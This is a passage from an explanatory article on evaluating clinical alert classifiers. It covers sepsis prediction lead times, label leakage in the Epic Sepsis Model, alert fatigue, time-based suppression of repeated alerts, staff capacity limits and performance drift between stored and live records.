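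Their case against fixed values is stronger where alerts repeat. A formula with one value for each cell of the confusion matrix works only if the total value depends only on how many predictions fall in each cell. The alert that first warns a nurse and the fourth alert that interrupts her both count as true positives, but no single value suits both. Someone could keep net benefit by counting each caught event once and subtracting the harm of repeats separately. For the worked example, this would give B − H, or −0.2 in total, which is the same accounting in another form. The utility-based metrics add u-recall, which shows how much benefit a better classifier could still bring. Neither approach determines what the values should be, but researchers have measured some of the things the values depend on, especially how early an alert comes.

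### Alerts that tell staff what they already know

Lead time is the time between a correct alert and the event. Sepsis studies usually measure it up to the moment when the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. By then a doctor may have been treating the patient for hours, so an alert that counts as early may give the doctor no new information.

Wong and colleagues checked for this at the four health systems where they tested version 2 of the Epic model. If a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the definition, the researchers changed the time of the event to that of the earliest such order. They then scored the model again, counting each hospital encounter once.

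| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead before the definition | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
| Median lead before clinicians acted | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the model's predictions reflected more than the doctors' actions. Lead times changed more. At Oregon, two-thirds of the apparent lead time disappeared, and about a quarter of the correct alerts came no earlier than the clinician's first order.

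These lead times cover only the patients the model caught, at thresholds chosen to catch 60% of sepsis encounters before onset. So at Emory, the model gave 1.4 hours or more of warning for at most about 30 of every 100 analysed patients with sepsis. The analysis leaves out patients who met the definition within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. Their share of sepsis encounters ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. Including them lowers recall at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

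A more basic difficulty is that staff at all four systems were receiving the model's alerts. Some of the orders used to mark the moment of recognition may have been responses to an alert, in which case the lead time partly measures how long staff took to respond. Without alerts, clinicians might have acted later, which would make the model's real advantage larger, or at the same time, which would mean the alerts made no difference. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have changed the timing of orders. They found that the model often gave a high score before anybody acted, which is necessary for a useful alert but doesn't prove that the alerts were useful.

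The earlier version of the model did much worse on this kind of test. After a 2021 study at the University of Michigan, MedCity News (2021) reported that the model had raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients. Andrew Wong, who led that study and later the one at four systems, said the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined why in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. As the first sign that clinicians were treating or investigating sepsis, they used the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then scored the old model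 three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Because 4.9% of patients had sepsis, a program that flagged patients at random would also have a precision of about 5%. Kamran's team call the cause label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the model's input data. The old model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score could rise because a doctor had already decided to treat. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said the team suspected that some of the data encoded the clinicians' own suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

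The drop to 0.47 probably overstates the effect a little. Any model would lose some accuracy when scoring patients earlier, because it would have fewer test results to work with. Doctors also order lactate tests for patients who turn out not to have sepsis, so the first order isn't always a sign that they had recognised it. When the researchers used only blood cultures as the sign, the AUROC was 0.53, and with only antibiotics and fluids it was 0.55, both still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

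Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patient outcomes. Both claims could be true. An alert that adds nothing to what an experienced team already knows might still help on a short-staffed ward where nobody has looked at the patient for hours. In that case the benefit depends on the ward, and the AUROC doesn't measure that benefit.

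Version 2 is a different type of model, and Wong and colleagues say it addressed earlier concerns about methods. They also ran the old model silently on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site, including on predictions made before clinicians acted. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to the current model, but they still show how a correct AUROC of 0.87 can come mostly from alerts that arrive after the doctor has begun treatment.

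Clinicians may start treating sepsis before the patient meets its formal definition. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians written descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. If clinicians acted that early in practice, an alert four hours before the patient met the definition would come three hours after treatment began.

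Clinicians may well be slower in practice, since sepsis is easier to recognise in a short description than in one of eight patients on a busy shift. At Michigan, Kamran and colleagues found that the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the definition of sepsis, though for a quarter of patients it came more than 11 hours before. The two studies also define sepsis differently. Even so, the survey suggests that a model trained to predict when patients will meet the definition learns to predict a time by which many clinicians would already want to have started treatment.

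### Too early and too late

*Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a public competition whose scoring depended on the timing of each prediction. Each program had to answer yes or no for every hour that a patient spent in intensive care. For a patient who developed sepsis, a yes earned points from 12 hours before onset until three hours after it, with a maximum of 1 point at six hours before. A yes lost 0.05 points if it came more than 12 hours before onset or if the patient never developed sepsis. A no lost nothing until six hours before onset, and then lost more with each hour, up to 2 points. The organisers rescaled the total so that a perfect program would score 1 and one that always answered no would score 0.

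Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) explain in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, the journal article on the results, that early answers carry a small penalty because very early predictions may be implausible or unhelpful. A nurse told that a patient could develop sepsis in two days can do little except keep watching. Six hours before onset, one correct yes offsets 20 false ones, which corresponds to acting on a risk of about 5%. The organisers say that hospitals could choose other values and times to suit their needs.

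Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), who entered the competition, proved that a program maximises a score of this kind exactly when it minimises a weighted count of its wrong answers. The weight on each hour is the difference between the points for a yes and the points for a no. Six hours before onset, the difference is 1 point. Three hours after onset, a yes earns nothing but a no loses 2 points, so the difference is 2. Answering yes instead of no therefore improves the score more three hours after onset than six hours before it, even though the organisers meant to reward early warning.

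Each hour is scored separately, so a repeated alert counts as much as a first alert would at that hour. Suppose a program says yes once, exactly six hours before onset, and no at every other hour. If the points rise and fall linearly, a perfect run of 15 yeses earns 17.5 points more for that patient than answering no throughout, while the single yes earns 1 point more. That one alert gives a nurse who acts on it nearly everything she needs, but it earns the program about 6% of the available credit.

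This scoring makes sense for a screen that staff read every hour, where a "no" might lead them to stand down. It is a poor fit for a system that interrupts people, because the program that interrupts them 15 times about one patient scores higher. In Handler and colleagues' scenarios, the value of an alert depends on whether an earlier one has gone out, so fixed hourly weights can't reproduce it.

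The competition also showed that scoring programs on timing can change which one looks best. Teams trained their programs on records from two hospital systems, and the organisers tested them on new patients from those two and from a third system unseen by the teams. The correlation between a program's rank by AUROC and its rank by competition score was 0.79 and 0.84 on the first two systems, but 0.05 on the third. The AUROC ranking hardly changed between systems, whereas the ranking by competition score on the third was almost unrelated to the rankings on the other two.

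Reyna and colleagues take this as evidence that their score detects failures to transfer that the AUROC misses. A likely reason is that thresholds suited to the first two hospital systems were wrong for the third. If so, the programs were still ranking patients sensibly, and some local tuning would have recovered part of the loss.

### Alarms that went with a change in care

Lead time shows whether an alert could have helped. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) looked for signs that alarms did help, using the records of 526 acutely ill patients who were monitored by sensors while receiving hospital care at home. It counted an alarm as useful if it was accompanied by a change in clinical management. The study compared three kinds of alarm. The first went off when heart rate, breathing rate or falls crossed limits set by the clinical team. The second used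 the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a standard points system based on vital signs. The third used a machine-learning program that looked for unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing and activity.

The precision for usefulness was 7.3% for the simple limits, 18.1% for machine learning and 24.7% for NEWS. Multiplying these by the published alarm rates gives the results for every 1,000 hours of monitoring one patient:

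| | Alarms | Useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple limits | 132 | 9.6 | 122 |
| Machine learning | 32 | 5.8 | 26 |
| NEWS | 5 | 1.2 | 4 |

The NEWS row is approximate because its published rate has only one significant digit. The study concludes that NEWS and machine learning show promise for reducing alarm fatigue, but that all three need improvement. Biofourmis, a digital-health company, paid for the research.

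A change in care doesn't prove that the alert caused it, since the doctor may have been planning it already, as with the sepsis alerts that followed an antibiotic order. Counting changes in care also leaves out cases in which a nurse checked the patient, found nothing wrong and was right to check. And several useful alerts may concern the same change. But this measure is closer to what staff care about than whether the patient met a formal definition within a fixed number of hours.

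NEWS has the highest precision but produces the fewest useful alarms, so the choice again depends on how many useless alarms a hospital will accept for each extra useful one. Moving from NEWS to machine learning adds about five useless alarms for each extra useful one, and moving from machine learning to the simple limits adds about 25. A hospital that would accept ten should choose machine learning, even though NEWS has higher precision and the simple limits produce more useful alarms.

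## Limited attention: suppressing repeats and capping alerts

The comparison between NEWS and the machine-learning alarms assumed that staff give the last alarm of a shift the same attention as the first. Recall and net benefit depend on the same assumption, because both count a correct alert in full whether or not anyone reads it.

If staff act on every alert, classifier A helps 300 patients with 490 alerts and classifier B helps 450 with 1,400. If they act on all of A's alerts but only half of B's, and can't tell the true ones from the false, A still helps 300 patients but B helps only 225. B helps more patients than A only if staff act on more than two-thirds of its alerts.

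### How people respond to more alerts

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the alerts their software shows them, and most people blame alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard alerts after receiving too many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for it. One is overload, where clinicians can't sort the useful alerts from the useless ones in the time they have. The other is that people get used to an alert and notice it less each month.

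The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccines and screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Fixed rules triggered all of these alerts, so the study is evidence about alerts in general and not about classifiers.

The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit had an acceptance rate of 15.8%, compared with 26.7% for the others. After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder to the same clinician about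 the same patient within a year) was associated with a 10% lower rate.

If the 30% drop holds at every level, going from two reminders per visit to three raises the number accepted by only 5%, since 3/2 × 0.7 is 1.05. Going from three to four lowers it by 7%. So beyond about three reminders per visit, each extra one would reduce the total accepted. This is an extrapolation from differences between clinicians, and it may not describe what happens when a clinic adds a reminder.

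Ancker and colleagues found no sign that seeing more patients lowered acceptance, or that the response to six newly introduced reminders weakened over time. Other research they cite is mixed. In one study, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but a review found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which fits the overload explanation badly.

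Ignoring an alert can be the right decision. A doctor who dismisses a reminder for the third time may have had a good reason the first time, and acceptance rates don't separate such dismissals from those caused by fatigue. Alert fatigue is unlikely to go away by itself, though. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of general practitioners' attitudes and experiences, describes a steady increase in the reminders doctors receive during consultations.

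Ancker and colleagues see cutting repeated alerts as a promising way to reduce overrides. The repeats they studied could be months apart, whereas a sepsis model can repeat an alert after 15 minutes, so the case for cutting repeats is probably stronger for sepsis models.

### Thirteen predictions and a 40-minute pause

The simplest way to cut repeats is time-based suppression. After an alert goes out, the system sends no more about that patient for a set time, whatever the classifier predicts. Handler and colleagues call this snoozing. Their made-up example has two events and thirteen predictions, one every ten minutes, and each alert starts a 40-minute pause.

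| Minute | What was coming | Prediction | Without a pause | With a 40-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | Nothing | Negative | – | – |
| 20 | Nothing | Positive | False alert | False alert |
| 30, 40, 50 | Nothing | Positive | Three false alerts | Silence |
| 60 | Nothing | Negative | – | – |
| 70 | Event 1 | Negative | – | – |
| 80 | Event 1 | Positive | First warning | First warning |
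| 90 | Event 1 | Negative | – | – |
| 100 | Event 1 | Positive | Repeat | Silence |
| 110 | Event 2 | Positive | First warning | Silence |
| 120 | Event 2 | Positive | Repeat | First warning |

Without the pause, staff get eight alerts, six of them unwanted (four false alerts and two repeats). With it, they get three alerts, one of them unwanted, and still hear about both events. U-precision, which compares the benefit of the alerts with their harm, rises from 0.31 to 0.67, and u-recall stays at 1.

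Ordinary metrics don't reflect this improvement. If the tester counts a silenced prediction as a negative one, the four correct alerts become two, and recall falls from 67% to 33%, although staff learned of both events. If the tester leaves silenced predictions out, a pause that hid an event completely would carry no penalty. Handler and colleagues think suppression had attracted little interest because, by these metrics, it looks like the usual trade of recall for precision.

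The example is also a near miss. At minute 110, the pause silenced the first correct alert about the second event. Staff heard about that event only because the pause ended at minute 120, just as the classifier made another positive prediction. Applying other pauses to the same thirteen predictions gives these results:

| Pause | Unwanted alerts | Warning of event 1 | Warning of event 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
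| None | 6 | Minute 80 | Minute 110 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | Minute 80 | Minute 120 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | Minute 80 | Minute 110 |
| 40 minutes | 1 | Minute 80 | Minute 120 |
| 50 minutes | 1 | Minute 80 | None |
| 70 minutes | 1 | Minute 100 | None |
| 100 minutes | 1 | None | Minute 120 |

Pausing alerts for ten more minutes would have missed the second event without preventing any more unwanted alerts. Staff learn of the second event earlier with the 30-minute pause than with the 20-minute one, only because of when the pauses end. Handler and colleagues recognise that too long a pause can miss events, but their scoring rules don't penalise the ten-minute delay.

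A timer can't distinguish a repeat from the first sign of something new. Handler and colleagues suggest a variant in which a prediction can end the pause early if it is more certain than the one that started it. The alert at minute 110 would then have gone through only if its score was higher than the score at minute 80.

### About ten blood-pressure events

Handler and colleagues also tried suppression on real data, a public series of blood-pressure readings. After each reading, their model predicted whether systolic pressure would exceed 140 in the next 24 hours, so that the user could change their behaviour for the rest of the day. The researchers wanted to warn of about half the events with as few unwanted alerts as possible.

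Without a pause, the best threshold was 27.5%. The system caught half the events and sent 23 unwanted alerts, and 18% of its alerts were for a new event. With a 24-hour pause and a threshold of 25%, it still caught half the events but sent 11 unwanted alerts, and 31% of its alerts were for a new event.

These percentages imply a very small test. If 23 unwanted alerts were 82% of the total, there were 28 alerts, and five of them announced an event. The second set of figures also implies five such alerts, out of 16. Since those five were half the events, there were about ten events in all, and the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 19% to 81%. One more missed event would have lowered that share to 40%.

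Handler and colleagues' choice of settings is a further reason for caution. They tried combinations of threshold and pause and picked the best one, and they mention no separate data on which they then checked it. With ten events and many combinations, some will do well by luck, as the table of pauses above suggests. The fall in unwanted alerts is easy to believe, since a 24-hour pause limits the system to about one alert a day. The claim that this reduction does not lead to more missed events needs a larger test on fresh data.

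### An eight-hour mute for sepsis alerts

Tuttle and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with the Epic sepsis model when they muted further alerts about a patient for eight hours after any score of 25 or more. The AUROC per prediction fell from an already low 0.62 to 0.53. They think the mute hid the alerts that mattered. Patients who later develop sepsis often have a high score more than eight hours before onset. That score counts as a false alert, and the mute that follows can hide a correct alert closer to onset.

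Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold nine hours before onset. The alert counts as false, and the system sends no more alerts until one hour before onset. Without muting, the median warning for patients the model caught was two hours, so a mute that ends this late could use up most of the useful time.

How much a pause can hide depends on its length relative to the prediction window. An alert inside the window is itself a warning, so only an alert sent before the window opened can hide the event. The pause after that alert ends no later than one pause-length after the window opens. If the window is six hours and the pause four, at least two hours remain in which the system can send an alert, provided the score is still high. If the pause is as long as the window, as in the test by Tuttle and colleagues and in the blood-pressure experiment, no time may remain. In the thirteen predictions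 above, the second event had a window of only two predictions, or 20 minutes, which is why a 40-minute pause was risky.

But an AUROC of 0.53 doesn't prove that staff missed events, because it is calculated from every hourly prediction. Suppose one group of patients will develop sepsis in eight hours and another group won't. Without a mute, the model would flag the same 60% of the first group and 10% of the second every hour. For a yes-or-no output, the AUROC is (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2, so it would be 0.75 in each hour. If muted predictions count as negative, the AUROC is 0.75 in the first hour and 0.5 in the next seven, when the system flags nobody. The average is 0.53, which matches the published figure only by coincidence. Staff still hear about the same patients at the same time as they would without the mute.

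The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Handler and colleagues asked whether each event got at least one alert, while Tuttle and colleagues asked whether the output at any given hour separated patients who would soon develop sepsis from the rest. A mute will nearly always score poorly on the second measure, because it suppresses alerts for the patients with the highest predicted risk. The danger that Tuttle and colleagues describe is still real, and the second event in the worked example shows how it happens. To settle the matter, we would need the share of sepsis patients who got at least one alert in the last eight hours, both with and without the mute, but Tuttle and colleagues give only the AUROC for the muted alerts.

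### Alarm rates in Berlin

The largest measurement of how much suppression reduces the alert burden comes from Do and colleagues, who silenced each patient's alarms for four hours after one went off. The table shows alarms per patient per hour in the Berlin and US records, at 80% recall with the six-hour window.

| | Berlin, sepsis | Berlin, no sepsis | US, sepsis | US, no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
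| Without a pause | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| With a four-hour pause | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The pause removed about three-quarters of the alarms everywhere. On a 20-bed unit in Berlin where nobody was developing sepsis, it would cut the number from 11 an hour to about three, which is still about one every 20 minutes.

The pause did little to make the alarms more informative. In Berlin, a patient with sepsis set off 1.3 times as many alarms per hour as a patient without it, both with and without the pause. With the pause, a patient whose score never dropped below the threshold would set off an alarm every four or five hours, or 0.20 to 0.25 an hour. The patients with sepsis came close to that rate, so for them the alarm worked much like a timer. A pause can reduce the number of alarms from a weak model, but a nurse learns hardly more from each remaining alarm than before.

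The alarm rates don't show how many sepsis cases still got a timely alarm. Because the pause was two hours shorter than the prediction window, it could have delayed warnings but would rarely have blocked them.

Suppression works best when false alerts come in clusters, as the Epic model's do, and when staff need only one warning to act. It is most dangerous when the first alert is false and the patient then gets worse. A nurse who has checked the patient, found nothing and received no further alerts for eight hours may reasonably conclude that the patient is well. A hospital can reduce that risk by keeping the pause much shorter than the prediction window and allowing a new alert during the pause if the score is clearly higher.

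### When staff can handle only so many

Even people who never tire of alerts have limited time to act on them. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated how this limit affects the benefit of a model at Stanford Hospital. The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year, and a high estimate prompts the medical team to offer advance care planning, a conversation about the care the patient would want if seriously ill.

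An experienced nurse reviewed 178 admissions and judged about 29% of the patients suitable. The model's AUROC against her judgement was 0.86. The researchers then simulated 5,000 days with an average of 9.4 admissions each, measuring benefit in health-care costs. By their figures, a conversation with a suitable patient saves $8,472 and one with an unsuitable patient wastes $3,324, so acting on any predicted risk above 28% saves money on average.

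If the team can hold only one conversation a day, it gets just under half the benefit it would get with unlimited time. With five a day, it gets nearly all of it. Delays in arranging conversations also reduce the benefit, because conversations often involve the family and 57% of hospital stays last three days or less. If a conversation takes two days on average to arrange, the benefit falls to about 75% of the maximum, and if it takes four days, to 62.5%. With three slots a day, two days to arrange a conversation and one patient in ten declining, the benefit is about 66%, although the AUROC is the same in all these cases.

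In the simulation, following up missed patients after discharge brought more benefit than adding staff for an extra daily slot in hospital, whatever the starting number of slots, even if only half the follow-ups succeeded. The dollar figures are based on a trial from 2002 and 2003, and Jung and colleagues accept that spending is a poor measure of whether care respects patients' wishes.

The simulation favors the model by applying the daily cap only to suitable patients, so false positives never used up a slot. Suppose a team has three slots and seven flagged patients, four of them suitable. The simulation gives all three slots to suitable patients, but a team that can't tell which patients are suitable would reach an average of 1.7 suitable patients.

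### Flags that nobody can act on

Jung and colleagues count a suitable patient as a false negative if the model flagged them but the team had no time to see them. Handler and colleagues object to this relabelling. If the model flags all five suitable patients on a day with three slots, its recall is 60%. If it flags all ten suitable patients on another day with three slots, its recall is 30%, so a perfect classifier appears to get worse when more patients need help.

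The relabelling does no harm when calculating the total benefit or choosing a threshold, because an unseen patient gains nothing whatever the label. Handler and colleagues accept that it helps with choosing a threshold, and they are right that it misleads when used to judge the classifier. Their method values a correct flag at zero if nobody can act on it, so the five-patient day has a u-recall of 100%. But u-recall doesn't show that two of the five patients went without a conversation, which a manager needs to know when deciding whether to hire another doctor.

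Under both methods, recall beyond capacity has no value, and in practice it can do harm. Suppose six patients are suitable on a day with three slots. At a high threshold, the model flags four patients, three of them suitable. At a lower one, it flags eight, five of them suitable. Recall rises from 50% to 83%, but if the team sees flagged patients in random order, the average number of suitable patients it reaches falls from 2.3 to 1.9.

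If the team sees the highest-risk patients first, lowering the threshold neither helps nor harms. Precision among the top K describes this situation, which is realistic for a morning review of yesterday's admissions but not for sepsis alerts, because they arrive one at a time.

A shortage of slots also raises the risk threshold for acting. If five patients have risks of 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, all five are above the 28% threshold at which a conversation is worthwhile. But with only three slots, seeing the fourth patient means not seeing one of the first three, so the working threshold that day is between 50% and 60%. On a quiet day it is 28% again. Any fixed threshold will therefore send too many patients on some days and leave slots empty on others.

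### Four hundred apps a month

Security teams face the same limit when they check software for malicious code. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, studied Android apps that arrived between 2022 and 2024, with analysts able to label 400 a month. The classifier classifies every app, and the analysts review its least confident predictions. The review helps only if the classifier's mistakes are among them.

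The researchers compared 16 combinations of a classifier and a way of scoring its uncertainty. The 400 most uncertain apps contained 17% to 31% of the month's errors, depending on the combination. Picking 400 apps at random would have found about 12%.

In a typical month of the study, with 3,400 apps and an error rate of 8.1%, there would be about 275 errors. The best combination would send 84 of them to the analysts and miss the other 191. The analysts had time for all 275, so the shortfall comes from the ranking, not the budget. Some classifiers even had above-average error rates on their most confident predictions, and reviewing uncertain cases never catches those errors.

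F1 was a poor guide to the share of errors a classifier caught within the budget. The classifier with the best F1, 43.5%, caught the largest share, but one with a nearly average F1 of 38.5% did almost as well. Another, with a slightly higher F1 of 39.1%, caught only 17% of the errors with one uncertainty score and 27% with another, although its predictions were the same.

Herzog and colleagues also tested a threshold in place of a fixed list. At the start of each month, they set it to the level that would have sent analysts an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. A quota of 400 was 11.7% of arrivals on average, but the threshold sent between 8.9% and 23.6%, depending on the combination. At the top of that range, analysts would have received about twice as many apps as they had time for, even with the monthly resets.

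## Data and outcomes that change after launch

A classifier may do worse in use than in the test because the data have changed, even if the hospital counts alerts in the right unit, weighs them sensibly and has enough staff to answer them. Recalculating the metric can distinguish this problem from a wrong workflow assumption. Tuttle and colleagues, for example, could change the AUROC a great deal just by counting the same scores differently. If the live system produces different scores from those in the test, or the hospital records outcomes differently, no choice of metric will make the test results match performance in use.

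### Values that reach the record late

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at noon but enters it at 3 p.m., recording the time as noon. A test on stored records will use that reading to make a prediction for 1 p.m., but the live system would not have had it yet. Stored records also contain later changes. Doctors alter the dates of drug orders, and at the University of Michigan the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result.

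In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues worked out how to separate such effects from ordinary change over time. Their model estimates each day how likely a patient in the University of Michigan's hospital is to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea. They trained it on hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, then ran it live on 26,864 stays from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing clinicians the scores.

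Comparing the live year with a test on the year before would mix two changes, the year and the source of the data. The test records came from a research database, which receives most data between a day and a week after staff enter them. The live data came from the hospital's own systems within eight hours. To separate the two changes, the researchers extracted the live year's 26,864 stays from the research database after the year ended and scored them again.

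| | Stored records, 2019–20 | Stored records, 2020–21 | Live data, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 25,341 | 26,864 | 26,864 |
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 between the earlier test and live use. The change of year raised it by 0.005 and the switch to live data lowered it by 0.016, so the data pipeline, the software that collects and converts the inputs, accounts for the whole fall. But the evidence is thin. Only 188 of the live patients became infected, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from −0.033 to 0.056. Ötles and colleagues call the pipeline's effect small and not statistically significant.

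The pattern is reversed for the Brier score, where the change of year accounts for 0.023 of the rise and the live data for only 0.003.

These Brier scores are very high for an infection that affects fewer than 1% of patients, since predicting the average risk for everybody would score about 0.006. Infected patients can add at most 0.007, so nearly all of the Brier score comes from uninfected patients, whose typical highest risk score must have risen from about 0.40 to about 0.43 between the two years. Higher risk scores at an unchanged threshold mean more false alerts, which fits the fall in precision from 3.6% in the earlier year to 2.6% in live use, or from about 27 false alerts per true alert to about 37. Staff would notice the extra false alerts far more than a change of 0.01 in the AUROC.

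To find out which inputs were responsible, the researchers took data from the first half of the live year and replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored versions. Replacing the records of drugs given in earlier hospital stays raised the AUROC the most, from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system had to piece each drug history together from two sources because recent records take time to reach the research database. Using the stored vital signs lowered the AUROC by 0.003, so the later record isn't always more useful.

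Some of these differences are ordinary software faults. For example, the two pipelines converted the codes for a patient's location in different ways, which using the same program for both would fix. Records that change after the event are harder to handle. Ötles and colleagues switched from drug orders, which doctors often cancel or edit, to records of the drugs patients actually received, which come later but change less. They would also like databases to keep a full history of their contents, so that a test could use only the data the live system had at the time.

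This was one model at one hospital, and it made one prediction a day. A sepsis model that scores patients every 15 minutes leaves much less time for late entries to arrive, so its performance could drop more.

### Inputs that come from treatment

An input can also arrive on time and still be useless for early warning, like the antibiotic orders that the first Epic Sepsis Model used. Extracting the data twice wouldn't reveal this problem, because the orders appear in both the live data and the stored records. Even the AUROC of 0.87 that Kamran and colleagues found over whole hospital stays was based on scores from the model's everyday operation, as University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains.

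Whether using the antibiotic order as an input is a flaw depends on the workflow. A hospital could reasonably use it to count last month's sepsis cases. It becomes a flaw when a nurse needs a warning before the doctor has acted, and in that case the data problem and the broken workflow assumption are the same.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study led by Andrew Wong at Michigan, found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most, and they made up 7% of all those with sepsis.

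The two AUROCs use different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. It measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

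Timing, definition and hospital all differed, so any of them could have contributed to the fall to 0.63. Kamran and colleagues found a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 within one hospital and one set of scores, which shows that timing alone could cause a fall this large but doesn't prove that it did here. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in two county emergency departments in Houston, where the median warning time was 0 minutes.

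Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the outside tests of this first version and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). AUROCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The pooled estimate rests on only three studies, one of which supplied nine of the eleven sites and 87% of the 922,754 encounters. The other two come from Michigan in overlapping years, so some patients were probably counted twice.

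Patel and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortfall, including overfitting to the development data, different patients, drift over time and different thresholds. Thresholds can't explain a lower AUROC because they don't affect it, but the data can't separate the other causes. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. That result may have carried over better because transfers and deaths have definite times and hospitals record them in much the same way.

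Epic has since revised the sepsis model. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, adopted a more common definition of onset and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients. The second version did better in Wong and colleagues' tests. Dutta and colleagues found that excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics lowered its AUROC slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others.

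### Different patients and a different definition

A model can also be used on patients unlike the ones in its training data. The neural network that Do and colleagues trained on US intensive care records had an AUROC of 0.84 on US patients held back from training and 0.67 on patients in Berlin, counting every prediction in both cases.

In Berlin, 43% of patients were on drugs that raise blood pressure, compared with 13% in the US records, and 10.3% of stays involved sepsis, compared with 5.6%. Doctors' habits probably differed too. The network's inputs included markers for missing measurements, so it could learn when US doctors tend to order a test, and Berlin doctors may order the same test at other times.

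The definition of sepsis also changed. The standard definition requires both antibiotics and a laboratory culture as the sign that doctors suspected an infection. Berlin's records had no data on cultures, so Do and colleagues used at least three days of antibiotics instead. Only 74% of the US patients who counted as having sepsis had taken antibiotics for that long, so about a quarter would not have counted under the Berlin rule.

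Because the two sets of records differ in all these ways, the study can't show how much each difference contributed to the fall of 0.17. Scoring the US patients under the Berlin definition would measure the effect of the definition, and training a new model in Berlin would show how well a model can do with those patients and records. The change of country is a poor explanation by itself, because in the researchers' earlier work, models trained on the same US data lost 0.07 and 0.09 on two European data sets but 0.10 on another American one.

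Some results suggest that the network had learned local patterns. On the US patients, its AUROC stayed well above 0.5 even 100 hours before onset, which is too early for signs of sepsis itself, but in Berlin it dropped towards 0.5 that far ahead. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did worse than the network on the US records but matched or beat it in some of the Berlin tests.

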